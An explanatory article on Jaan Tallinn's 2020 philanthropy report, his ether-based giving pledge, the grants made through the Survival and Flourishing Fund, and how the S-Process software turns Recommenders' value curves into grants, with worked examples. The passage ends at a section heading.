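# Jaan Tallinn's 2020 philanthropy report and the S-Process

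## What Tallinn pledged and what he reported for 2020

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, published his 2020 philanthropy report on 27 April 2021 as a two-sentence post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). He reported $4.3 million in grants for the year and compared that total with a minimum he had publicly pledged. Most of the money went through the grant rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects and evaluates applications on behalf of donors. Four more yearly reports followed.

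Tallinn co-founded the internet calling service Skype and was one of its first engineers. He then invested early in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic. His Anthropic stake made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). He is also a large funder of work on existential risk, the risk that some event ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Kahn's *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (2020) names him as a co-founder of two organisations in that field, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. Of these risks, AI worries him most. In December 2026 he was calling for a moratorium on training further models, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026).

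### How the giving came to run through SFF

Before SFF existed, Tallinn gave partly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US charity that provides free services to university groups working on existential risk. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, founded BERI in 2017. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. BERI used some of his money to make grants to other organisations. It then announced that it would hand over this grantmaking, with Critch overseeing the change, and SFF took on most of it in 2019.

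The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) traces its start to a 2019 grant of about $2 million from BERI, which had received the money from Tallinn. In 2019 and 2020, SFF both organised grant rounds and provided some of the money for them. It now describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it runs the applications and evaluation while donors decide where their own money goes.

The rounds use the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", a procedure and software that combine several people's valuations of the applicants into grant amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019), six Recommenders, the people who evaluate applications, already used it in the last quarter of 2019. That round allocated money from two Funders, Tallinn and SFF. Before it opened, the organisers expected to give out $1 million to $2 million.

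Two rounds followed in 2020, the arrangement's first full calendar year after a few months of operation in 2019. The organisers planned to grant $0.8 million to $1.5 million in the first round. As in 2019, they could fund only charities, so a project without charitable status had to find a charity to sponsor it. The second round added another outside donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists him as a Funder alongside Tallinn and SFF.

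### The pledge

In 2020, Tallinn announced in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* that he had put up a page with his giving policies and "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024". He said he did this "for common knowledge". Announcing a minimum amount lets other people check each year whether he met it, and gives organisations in a small field some idea of how much money is coming.

From the report on 2021 onwards, Tallinn states his commitment for each year as at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The low for 2021 was $718.11, so he owed at least $14,362,200, which he rounds to $14.4 million.

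Pledging in ether is unusual, but it suits the way Tallinn holds his wealth. He told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of it in cryptocurrency, and that he donated coins directly because selling them first would have incurred capital gains tax and left less to give. A five-year pledge of a fixed number of dollars is risky for someone in that position, because a market collapse would shrink his fortune but not the pledge. Pledging in ether reduces that risk because the dollar value of the pledge would fall too.

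Using the year's lowest price adds a second protection. If Tallinn funds all his grants by selling ether, 20,000 coins will cover the year's commitment whichever day he sells, leaving taxes and fees aside, because the price that day is at or above the year's low. Over the four years from 2021 to 2024, the pledge could therefore cost him no more than 80,000 ether. He also knows on 1 January that the year's commitment cannot exceed 20,000 times that day's price, because the year's low cannot be higher than the price on any day of the year.

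The pledge is less favourable to the organisations that hope for grants. The lowest price on any day sets their guaranteed minimum for the whole year, even if the price recovers within a week, and a crash in December can lower it after they have made their budgets. Ether's price varies enough for this to matter. Kahn reports a gift of 350 ether in January 2018, worth about $434,000 at the time, or $1,240 a coin. At that price 20,000 ether would have been worth $24.8 million, some $10 million more than at the 2021 low. Using the year's average price would have tied the pledge to Tallinn's wealth just as well and been better for recipients. They do benefit from any lasting rise, as they would not have under a fixed sum. The yearly low rose from $718.11 in 2021 to $2,100 in 2024, so the guaranteed amount nearly tripled. But the formula sets only a total, so no single organisation had a claim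 on any of it.

The rule for 2020 is less clear. The formula appears in the reports on 2021 through 2024, but Tallinn's April 2021 post mentions a "minimum commitment" without giving the dollar amount or explaining how he set it. He may have used the same formula or a fixed sum for the first year, so the later reports don't establish that the formula applied to 2020.

### The April 2021 post

The two-sentence post announces that Tallinn has updated his philanthropy page with the results for 2020. It reports that he made $4.3 million of "endpoint grants", "mostly via SFF's grant rounds", and beat the minimum "by about 2x". If that means he gave about twice the minimum, the minimum was a little over $2 million.

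In the post, Tallinn does not explain how the S-Process works, why he trusts it, which grants he thought best or what he would change. A reader had suggested under the pledge that a worked example of the S-Process would help people give feedback on it, but he does not include one. In the comments on the post, someone asked whether he had lost interest in research on ageing. Tallinn answered that he had always ranked longer human lives below "civilisation's life extension", his phrase for reducing existential risk, but that he was happy to fund both, especially as the two causes compete little for talent.

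Kahn cites a 2019 estimate by another business publication that put Tallinn's net worth at $900 million, so $4.3 million is about half of one percent of his wealth. The ratio is rough because both the estimate and the prices of his holdings were uncertain, but it suggests that the first year's minimum was easy to exceed.

Tallinn counts money as an "endpoint grant" when it goes to the organisation that will use it. He does not count transfers between intermediaries or overhead.

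The history of SFF shows why a donor would want such a rule. Tallinn gave BERI the roughly $2 million that started the fund, BERI granted it to SFF, and SFF could then grant it to, say, a research institute. Adding up every transfer would give about $6 million of philanthropy, while counting only the last one gives the $2 million the institute received, however many organizations the money passes through. Counting this way also means a donor can't meet a yearly pledge just by moving money into a fund and leaving it there.

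Applying the rule takes some judgement. In his report on 2021, Tallinn noted that the year's total included $1.9 million for four organisations that make grants of their own, and that some of this probably did not belong in it. He left it in because he would still have given about $20 million without it, against a commitment of $14.4 million. He made no such remarks about 2020, so it is hard to tell whether the $4.3 million includes any grants that SFF made as a Funder in its own right, from money that had once been his.

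### The later years

Tallinn gave more than the minimum he had pledged every year, but the margin varied widely. It was narrowest in 2022, when he gave $23 million against a commitment of $19.9 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview*. *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* shows that he nearly doubled his giving the next year, while the commitment rose by a fifth. He gave the most in 2024, the last year of the pledge, when the commitment had grown to $42 million and he reported giving $51 million in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.

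| Year | Lowest price of ether | Commitment | Endpoint grants reported | Grants ÷ commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | a little over $2 million (implied) | $4.3 million | about 2 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 1.5 |
| 2022 | $993.64 | $19.9 million | $23 million | 1.2 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8 million | $44 million | 1.8 |
| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42 million | $51 million | 1.2 |

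The reported grants total about $144 million over the five years. 3 percent of that was for 2020, so the first report describes the arrangement while it was still small. From 2021 to 2024, the formula required almost exactly $100 million, and Tallinn gave $140 million.

Tallinn's yearly figures do not all include the same expenses. The $23 million for 2022 and the $44 million for 2023 include some administrative costs, and the 2023 figure also includes software development. Without these, the totals are $22.9 million and $43.2 million. For 2024 he excluded such costs from the headline figure and listed them separately, at $2 million. The differences are too small to affect whether he kept his pledge. His first figure for early 2025 excluded "2024 grants that were slow to disburse", which suggests that he counts a grant in the year he decided on it, even if he paid it later.

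In the report on 2021, Tallinn mentioned a large charitable project that he had left out of the year's total and might report later. He expected to need it if the price of ether held up, because the S-Process alone could not handle the increased amounts. Applicants still had plenty of uses for the money. In a later comment explaining an experiment meant to help them raise money from other donors too, Tallinn called SFF's funds "ridiculously contested".

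The pledge ended with 2024, so Tallinn did not owe a report on 2025, and he does not appear to have published one. In April 2025 he wrote that he had already made more than $4 million of endpoint grants in the first quarter and had pledged at least $10 million to that year's SFF round. He was the only Funder in that round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. A reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest, given how soon he thought powerful AI might arrive. Tallinn had no such plan. He replied that his timelines were quite uncertain and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

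The rounds have kept growing since. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round, up from an earlier estimate of $14 million to $28 million. This total does not measure Tallinn's own giving, because the round also allocates money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and because it consists of recommendations, which can differ from what the donors later pay.

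## Which organisations received the money

After each round, SFF publishes a table of recommended grants that lists the Funder, recipient and amount. Tallinn's grants in the two tables for 2020 add up to about $3.6 million of the $4.3 million he reported. Three-quarters of that $3.6 million came in the second round, SFF-2020-H2.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 16 grants from Tallinn in that round, totalling $2.705 million. Three organisations received 62 percent of the money. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, got $779,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also in Berkeley, got $543,000. It did mathematical research on how to make very capable AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn had co-founded, got $347,000. It campaigns and makes grants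 on risks from powerful technologies.

The other 13 grants were smaller, and several recipients also got money from the round's other two Funders, SFF itself and Jed McCaleb.

| Organisation | What it did | From Tallinn | From SFF and McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Free services for university research groups | $247,000 | – |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Research on global catastrophes | $209,000 | – |
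| Topos Institute | Research in category theory, a branch of mathematics, and its uses | $151,000 | $144,000 |
| Median Group | Independent research on catastrophic risks | $98,000 | – |
| Modeling Cooperation | Computer models of competition in AI development | $74,000 | – |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | Teaching and research at Stanford University | $69,000 | $56,000 |
| Rethink Priorities | Research on which causes and projects do most good | $57,000 | – |
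| Research Scholars Programme, Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Posts for early-career researchers at Oxford | $30,000 | $218,000 |
| RadicalxChange | Advocacy for new voting and market rules | $26,000 | $13,000 |
| The Roots of Progress | Writing on the history of technology | $21,000 | $14,000 |
| Conference on AI, Ethics and Society | Academic conference | $20,000 | – |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | Workshops on reasoning | $19,000 | $235,000 |
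| Effective Thesis | Advice for students choosing thesis topics | $15,000 | – |

Tallinn's column alone gives a misleading picture of some recipients' funding. CFAR is near the bottom of that column but was the fifth-largest recipient across all three Funders. SFF gave $650,000, including $197,000 to five organisations that Tallinn did not fund in this round, among them groups working on charter cities and on voting reform. McCaleb gave $250,000, all to organisations that Tallinn also supported.

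CHAI benefited from a second grant. SFF lists Tallinn's $247,000 for BERI as general support, but CHAI (2020) described it as money for BERI's collaboration with CHAI. Together the two grants come to just over $1 million, or 38 percent of what Tallinn gave in the round.

About two-thirds of Tallinn's money went to organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. When a reader later asked why he, a European, spends so much in the United States, Tallinn answered that the options were better there. He added that when he first became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the Bay Area, apart from some people at FHI in Oxford. He found his collaborators in the Bay Area and kept working with them.

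Four of the recipients had ties to Critch, who co-developed the S-Process. He co-founded BERI and CFAR, did research at CHAI and had been a research fellow at MIRI, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Together, the four received 59 percent of Tallinn's money in the second round. SFF named only two of that round's six Recommenders, Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad, so it is not public whether Critch helped to evaluate the four.

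### Matching the tables to the $4.3 million

In the first round, SFF-2020-H1, Tallinn made 13 grants worth $920,000. MIRI received the most, $280,000. The Future Society, which works on AI policy, got $130,000, and LessWrong, the forum where Tallinn posts his reports, got $110,000. The smaller grants included $80,000 for Leverage Research, $40,000 for the forecasting group AI Impacts and $30,000 towards one person's master's degree in mental health at Johns Hopkins University. CHAI received nothing in this round, so MIRI was the largest direct recipient of Tallinn's money in the tables for the whole year, with $823,000.

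McCaleb was already a Funder in this first round. He gave $250,000 in each round and SFF gave $650,000 in each, which suggests that both had set fixed budgets. All the growth from the first round to the second came from Tallinn, whose listed grants nearly tripled.

| | Tallinn's money |
|---|---|
| SFF-2020-H1, 13 grants | $920,000 |
| SFF-2020-H2, 16 grants | $2,705,000 |
| Both rounds | $3,625,000 |
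| Reported for 2020 | $4.3 million |
| Not matched | about $675,000 |

The tables can account for about 84 percent of the reported total, which is consistent with Tallinn's remark that most of it went through SFF. Because he rounded the total, the remainder could be from $625,000 to $725,000.

The simplest explanation for the unmatched sum is that Tallinn made some grants outside SFF. He did so later. When a reader asked about SFF's totals for 2022 to 2024, he replied that about half of his philanthropy did not appear on SFF's page. If the whole unmatched sum for 2020 went to grants outside SFF, they made up only about 16 percent of his giving that year.

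The total Tallinn reported is too low to include all of SFF's own 2020 grants. Those came to $1.3 million, and adding them to his own would give $4.9 million, well over what he reported. Little of the $1.3 million can have come from the roughly $2 million that started the fund, because SFF had already listed $1.8 million of its own grants in 2019. If it paid everything it listed, it must have received more money.

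Grants recommended in late 2019 but paid in 2020 are another possibility. Tallinn's grants in that round total $1.09 million, so again only some of them would fit, unless some of the 2020 grants were never paid or were paid in 2021.

SFF warns that its tables are not records of payment. Some listed grants may never happen, because a Funder finds them too difficult or slow to arrange, and others may be added later. A table can also omit a grant that a Funder made. In 2020 any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but the Funder could still make it. Nobody outside the process can tell how much of the $675,000 went to vetoed organisations, if any did.

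A few grants in the second-round table look less certain to have been paid than the rest. Tallinn's $151,000 for the Topos Institute was "conditional support", with no conditions given, and the table lists no receiving charity for Effective Thesis. SFF's running list of all its grants shows the same amounts for this round, so no grants were added later. The list does differ on SFF's own $21,000 grant to the Center for Applied Utilitarianism. SFF first named the Centre for Effective Altruism as the receiving charity, but the list now shows "N/A", which may mean that the plan did not go ahead.

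Two recipients' announcements provide a partial check. After the first round, Baum's *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support* reported $90,000 from Tallinn and $50,000 from McCaleb, matching the table. After the second, CHAI, which received the year's largest grant, announced that it had received $799,000, $20,000 more than SFF lists. The difference could be a late adjustment or an error by either side. CHAI also credited the donation to SFF rather than Tallinn. Its announcement is dated 20 December 2020, so at least this grant arrived before the year ended.

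### How 2020 differed from late 2019

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave out more than it had planned in all three of these rounds. For the last round, its *SFF-2020-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2020) estimated a total of $2.5 million to $3 million, but the recommendations came to $3.6 million.

| | 2019-Q4 | 2020-H1 | 2020-H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned size of round | $1–2 million | $0.8–1.5 million | $2.5–3 million |
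| All listed grants | $2.01 million | $1.82 million | $3.605 million |
| Tallinn's listed grants | $1.09 million | $0.92 million | $2.705 million |
| Number of grants from Tallinn | 15 | 13 | 16 |
| Tallinn's largest grant | $150,000 | $280,000 | $779,000 |
| Top three recipients' share of Tallinn's money | 40% | 57% | 62% |
| Top three recipients' share of all Funders' money | 37% | 53% | 47% |

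At the end of 2019 Tallinn divided his money fairly evenly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists his largest grants as $150,000 each to the Topos Institute and Ought, a charity studying how AI could help people reason. The next largest were $140,000 to the Longevity Research Institute, $130,000 to a group planning how to feed people after a global disaster, and $120,000 to the Median Group. A year later he gave two and a half times as much in total, but made only one more grant than before. The three biggest grants accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. His median grant rose only from $50,000 to $71,500, so a typical small organisation received little of the new money.

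The tables are not enough to conclude that Tallinn had decided to back a few favourites. None of the top three recipients of late 2020 (CHAI, MIRI and FLI) appears as a recipient in the 2019-Q4 table. SFF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so the three may have applied in 2019 and failed, or they may never have applied. A large research centre entering the pool could produce the same pattern with no change in anyone's views.

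Concentration also depends on whose money one counts. For the three Funders together, the top three recipients' share rose from 37 percent to 47 percent, less than half as much as in Tallinn's figures alone. That share was highest in the first round of 2020, when LessWrong received $430,000 from the three Funders combined. The 2019 round covered one quarter and each 2020 round covered half a year, which partly explains the change in size.

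### The Longevity Research Institute

The largest recipient in the 2019-Q4 round was the Longevity Research Institute, a charity for research on ageing rather than existential risk. Tallinn gave it $140,000 and SFF gave it $160,000, for a total of $300,000, or 15 percent of the round. Neither 2020 round includes a grant to the institute or for any other research on ageing.

A reader asked under the 2020 report whether Tallinn had lost interest in research on ageing, with this institute in mind. Tallinn ranked the cause below existential risk, but he also believed the grants had stopped because the institute "simply haven't applied to more recent SFF grant rounds". If he was right, the biggest recipient of one round dropped out of the next two for reasons unrelated to a donor's priorities.

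Tallinn kept funding the cause, which fits what he told the reader, though his grants to it were modest next to his others. *jaan tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* mentions Impetus Grants, a programme that funds research on ageing, among that year's recipients. In the second half of 2021 he gave $103,000 through SFF to the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people at very low temperatures after death. In the 2026 round he was due to give the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation $1,000 outright and up to $189,000 more if it raised money elsewhere. Dustin Moskovitz, the round's other Funder, was due to give it $1.168 million.

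### What became of the recipients

CHAI, one of the three largest recipients, is still operating, and Critch still works there part-time. Much of the later SFF money for CHAI's work went through BERI, including $631,000 from Tallinn in the first half of 2023. Critch's work at CHAI received $898,000 in 2021.

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. It received no grants for its own work in the SFF rounds from 2021 to 2023. Its name still appears often in the tables for those rounds because it receives money on behalf of AI Impacts, so adding up every line that mentions MIRI would overstate its own funding.

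FLI, previously a recipient, was a Funder in an SFF round in the second half of 2023, providing $1.5 million for four organisations. Two of them, AI Impacts and the Future Society, had received money from Tallinn in 2020.

The University of Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, after part of its work had already moved elsewhere. SFF listed the Centre for the Governance of AI as part of FHI in its first round of 2021 and separately in its second. The Centre is still running, and in 2026 SFF recommended that Tallinn give it $552,000, plus $274,000 if it raises money from others.

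Four of the 16 recipients of Tallinn's grants in late 2020 also received grants in their own name in the 2026 round: BERI, CFAR, the Topos Institute and Modeling Cooperation. An organisation's absence from the later list is weak evidence of how well it did, because it may have closed, failed to persuade the Recommenders, found richer donors or not applied.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the 2020 grants as a group, and doing one now would be hard. Nearly all the grants were general support, which an organisation can spend on anything it does. An evaluator could judge what CHAI or MIRI produced in 2021 against its whole budget, but would then have to estimate what the organisation would have done without Tallinn's money, and whether another donor would have replaced that money.

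## How the S-Process turns judgements into grants

The S-Process combines the Recommenders' judgements of the applicants with the Funders' judgements of the Recommenders. Both groups enter their judgements into the software as marginal value functions, which are curves showing how much good one more dollar would do after a given amount has been allocated. The software works out the grant sizes from these curves, so nobody has to propose them. The participants can rerun it with a bigger budget, or with more trust in one Recommender, and see what would change. SFF calls these reruns simulations of "counterfactual delegation scenarios", which is where the S-Process gets its name.

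The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) described its late-2020 method only briefly. Recommenders drew a curve for each application in a spreadsheet and revised it as they talked with each other. The Funders drew similar curves for the Recommenders, and could adjust the resulting grants before deciding what they intended to pay. In 2021 two participants gave many more details, including how a Recommender specifies a curve, how the software divides the money and how a Recommender can hand some of it back. The 2020 spreadsheet may well have worked the same way, but SFF's description is not detailed enough to tell.

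### From applications to final curves

Organisations apply to a round, and the Funders choose who will evaluate them. In 2021 Tallinn did most of the choosing. He asked candidates whether they wanted to take part, then picked the final group using rules of thumb and a source of randomness. He wanted a variety of views and a mix of new and returning evaluators.

In 2021, each Recommender first looked through the list of applicants and declared conflicts of interest, which the group voted on. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about an organisation but could not direct money to it. This hurt the organisation less than losing a vote in an ordinary committee would, because any other Recommender could still fund it.

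The Recommenders then drew a first set of curves and looked further into the applicants that seemed worth the time, sometimes by meeting them. Not everyone had to study every application. The software helped them find cases where they disagreed, which they discussed in a series of meetings. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) later specified that Recommenders choose topics by approval voting, where each person marks every topic they would like to discuss. Recommenders could keep changing their curves until late in the last scheduled meeting.

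Finally, the Funders read the Recommenders' notes, reviewed recordings of the discussions and drew their curves for the Recommenders. The Funders' opinions significantly affected how much money each Recommender controlled. In the second half of 2021, the Recommender with the most money to direct to applicants had about twice as much as the one with the least.

### The three numbers behind a curve

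In 2021 a Recommender described each applicant with three numbers:

- the value of the first dollar, v0
- the amount at which further money is worth nothing, m
- the curvature of the line between those two points.

By default the line is straight. If x is the amount the organisation has already received, the value of its next dollar is

v(x) = v0(1 − x/m)

for x between zero and m. With v0 = 10 and m = $200,000, the first dollar is worth 10, the next dollar after $100,000 is worth 5, and after $200,000 more money does no good.

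Bending the line upwards keeps the value high for most of the range before it drops. This suits an organisation that has one project with a known cost and few ideas for spending more. Bending it downwards suits an organisation with one urgent need and many minor ones. A later version of the software accepts more varied shapes, but a curve still cannot rise, so a Recommender cannot use one to show that $20,000 would be useless to a project that needs at least $80,000 to start.

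These numbers determine the size of a grant indirectly. A Recommender with enough money keeps adding to an organisation until its next dollar is worth no more than a dollar elsewhere. If c is the value of that dollar elsewhere and the line is straight, the organisation ends up with

x = m(1 − c/v0).

With v0 = 10, m = $200,000 and c = 5, the grant is $100,000. Doubling m raises it to $200,000, while doubling v0 raises it only to $150,000. So the Recommender's guess about how much money an organisation could use can affect the grant more than how good they think its work is.

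Recommenders can easily get m wrong without noticing. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a Recommender in that year's round, describes an experienced colleague whose first curves gave no value to funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. After they discussed it, the colleague raised the limit for some applicants. Another Recommender, who suspected the story was about them, replied that the limit had made more sense in context.

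### How the software spends the money

Once it has the curves, the software repeats a short loop, here as a participant described it in 2021:

1. A Funder gives $1,000 to the Recommender whose next dollar it values most.
2. That Recommender gives the $1,000 to the organisation whose next dollar they value most.
3. The software updates all the curves and starts again.

The update links the participants' decisions. When one Recommender funds an organisation, the next dollar to that organisation becomes less valuable on the other Recommenders' curves too, so they are more likely to spend their money elsewhere. The Recommender who has just spent $1,000 also moves down the Funder's curve, making the others more likely to go next. If a Funder trusts two Recommenders equally and gives them the same falling curve, they alternate.

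When there are several Funders, each allocates its own money according to its own opinion of the Recommenders. This may partly explain why Tallinn, McCaleb and SFF gave such different sums to the same organisations in 2020.

In 2021 the list of applicants also included an imaginary organisation called "hold". Money that a Recommender gave to hold went back to the Funders for later rounds. Recommenders drew a curve for hold as they did for every other applicant, and this set a minimum standard. Once a Recommender valued a dollar kept for later more than a dollar for any real applicant, the rest of that Recommender's money went back. The value of keeping a dollar is hard to judge because it depends on how good future applicants will be and how well other people will choose among them.

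According to one Recommender, any member of the late 2021 group would have returned a substantial part of the money if they had controlled all of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each had favourites that the others didn't share.

### A worked example

Suppose a single Funder has $300,000 and trusts two Recommenders, A and B, equally. To keep the example short, the money moves in steps of $50,000 instead of $1,000. A and B take turns, starting with A, and all their lines are straight. Three organisations have applied.

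| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's curve | v0 = 10, m = $200,000 | v0 = 7, m = $300,000 | worth nothing |
| B's curve | v0 = 8, m = $200,000 | worth nothing | v0 = 9, m = $300,000 |

Recommender A likes organisation X best and then Y, while Recommender B likes Z best and then X. At each step, the Recommender whose turn it is funds whichever of the three organisations they think would make the next dollar most valuable.

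| Step | Recommender | Next dollar for X | Next dollar for Y | Next dollar for Z | $50,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 7 | 0 | X |
| 2 | B | 6 | 0 | 9 | Z |
| 3 | A | 7.5 | 7 | 0 | X |
| 4 | B | 4 | 0 | 7.5 | Z |
| 5 | A | 5 | 7 | 0 | Y |
| 6 | B | 4 | 0 | 6 | Z |

X gets $100,000, Y gets $50,000 and Z gets $150,000. The biggest grant goes to Z, which A considers worthless, while X, which both of them like, comes second. The calculation doesn't use A's opinion of Z, so the result would be the same if A thought Z harmful.

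A committee might instead average the two sets of curves and allocate the $300,000 accordingly. The first dollar would be worth 9 for X, but 4.5 for Z and 3.5 for Y, because Y and Z each have a single supporter. X would get $150,000, Y $50,000 and Z $100,000, so averaging moves $50,000 from the organisation with one enthusiast to X, which has two supporters.

SFF designed the S-Process to favour grants that at least one Recommender is excited about over grants that please everyone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) contains an example. Recommenders could publicly disown a grant in that round. The Charter Cities Institute, which works on new cities with their own rules, drew two such objections but still received a recommendation of $119,000.

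In that round, SFF also added a "synthetic mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves were the equally weighted average of everyone's. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in the round. Three organisations, the Future Society, Pour Demain and History Lab, got their whole recommendation from it. They probably had mild support from several Recommenders but were nobody's favourite.

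Averaging A's and B's values would require them to agree on what a value of 10 means. The S-Process doesn't require this, because A compares A's own numbers only with each other. If A multiplies every value by ten, so that X starts at 100 and Y at 70, only A's rows in the table above change, and A makes the same choices. Not needing a shared scale helps because there is no obvious unit for the good done by a dollar of research on existential risk.

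Under averaging, the same multiplication would make A's opinions outweigh B's entirely. X and Y would get $150,000 each and Z would get nothing, which is how A alone would divide the $300,000. Anyone who averages curves therefore has to put them on a common scale first. SFF describes its synthetic Recommender without saying how it did this.

### Whether honesty pays

One participant claimed in 2021 that the S-Process gives people less incentive to be dishonest than other systems. This is true of exaggeration, at least compared with plain averaging. Under averaging, someone can win control of the whole budget by multiplying all their values, which gains them nothing in the S-Process.

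Understating can still be advantageous. If A holds the views in the example but reports that X is worthless, A spends all three turns on Y. X still has no money at step 4, so B gives it $50,000, because the next dollar to X is worth 8 to B and the next dollar to Z is worth 7.5. The result is $50,000 for X, $150,000 for Y and $100,000 for Z.

To see whether A gains, add up the true value to A of every dollar the organisations receive, which is the area under A's honest curves. For a straight line this area is v0(x − x²/2m). With money in thousands of dollars:

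| | Value to A of X's grant | Value to A of Y's grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reports honestly | 750 | 321 | 1,071 |
| A reports X as worthless | 437.5 | 787.5 | 1,225 |

The lie raises A's total by about 14 percent, because A has got B to pay for part of X and spent the savings on Y, which B would never have funded. B loses because X and Z each get $50,000 less. A would also gain if the steps were very small, with A's total rising from about 1,076 to the same 1,225.

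But A has to predict B correctly. If B cares only about Z, no one funds X after A's lie, and A's total falls to 787.5. The same happens if B also lies and reports X as worthless. X then gets nothing, although A likes it best and B likes it second best. So lying is a gamble on what the other Recommenders will do, and the discussions that help them learn from each other also make them easier to predict.

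A later version of the algorithm reduces the temptation. Habryka, a Recommender in late 2020, described it in *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (2023), which announced a separate grant programme with Tallinn as its main Funder. He wanted to prevent "donor-chicken", in which donors wait to see whether somebody else will fund an organisation first.

In his version, each evaluator first spends their budget as if they were the only funder. When several evaluators fund the same dollar of an organisation's grant, they split its cost and get the rest back. For example, if four evaluators each give $1,000 to the same organisation, each gets a refund of $750. They spend the refunds on whatever they would fund next, and the software repeats the procedure until almost nothing is left to refund.

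With very small steps and honest reports, X would get about $99,000, Y about $83,000 and Z about $118,000 in the example, and A's total would be about 1,245. If A hid the interest in X, there would be no overlap to refund, and A's total would be 1,225, as before. This lie would leave A slightly worse off, because B already helps A pay for X when A reports honestly. Other lies might still work, since this is only one example.

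The Funders are another safeguard. Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, told Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026) that it is valuable for the Funder to move last. He was worried about this kind of gaming, in which someone avoids ranking an organisation highly because they expect others to recommend it first. A Funder who has heard A praise X in a meeting may wonder why A's curve for X is zero, and can direct less money through A. This works only if the Funder is willing to check, and a Recommender who keeps quiet about X is harder to catch.

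### What the Funders can still change

Moving last also lets the Funders see what their money would do before they commit it. In the version Habryka described to Chen, a Funder can watch the grants change as the amount changes. If the Funder in the example considered adding another $100,000, the simulation would run two more steps, giving Y and Z $50,000 more each and X nothing more. A Funder who dislikes the Recommenders' reasoning can cut a planned $2 million to $200,000 or withdraw completely.

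*SFF is very suboptimal* points out that the Recommenders learn the total budget and their own shares of it only at the end. They therefore have to draw curves that make sense for a wide range of amounts, including curves for applicants that would get money only if the Recommenders' first choices found it elsewhere.

In late 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also allowed the Funders "some final adjustments", but it didn't describe their size or give the figures before and after. Readers therefore can't tell from the published grants how closely Tallinn followed the software. He was free to talk to the Recommenders outside the process as much as he liked, and to ignore its results.

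Tallinn used this freedom in the second half of 2023. The S-Process recommended that he give $223,000 to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but he had already awarded it $1 million on his own before the round ended. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed both figures and treated the larger grant as replacing the recommendation.

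## What participants found good and bad in the method

The S-Process lets a donor hand over the work of choosing grants while keeping the final decision. Tallinn's yearly reports mostly give totals, so the arguments for the method come mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and from people who have served as Recommenders. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes the software as a way for philanthropists to delegate discussion to advisers they trust.

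An unusual project needs the support of only one person who understands it, whereas a committee would require a majority. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its Recommenders into groups called tracks. It reports that the three people in the Freedom Track directed $1.561 million to MIRI, the six in the Main Track $46,000, and the three in the Fairness Track nothing. A vote of all twelve might well have left MIRI with very little.

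Delegation also saves work, because the Recommenders can divide the applications according to what they know. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund required them only to skim each qualifying application.

The Funder learns more than which organisations were chosen. A reply to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, written by someone who works with the software, describes a chart that traces the money from the Funder through each Recommender to each organisation, and a table of the Recommenders' largest disagreements. A report agreed by a committee would leave out most of this information.

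### A Recommender's view of the 2021 round

The most detailed criticism comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was one of six Recommenders in the second half of 2021, in a round that allocated $9.6 million. In December 2021 he described four meetings that each lasted hours, along with private discussions, calls with applicants and many hours of reading. The Recommender who directed the most money directed twice as much as the one who directed the least, or three times as much counting the money they returned for later rounds.

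Mowshowitz had "nothing but praise" for the other Recommenders. He thought they had all taken the job seriously and tried to cooperate, despite plenty of chances to game the system. He could not see their private calculations, but he had little reason to flatter them, since he disagreed with much of what the group funded.

He also thought that a Recommender who behaved badly enough could lose influence over the money and not be invited back. SFF lists him as a Recommender again in 2024 and 2025, despite his strong criticism.

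### Asking for more money

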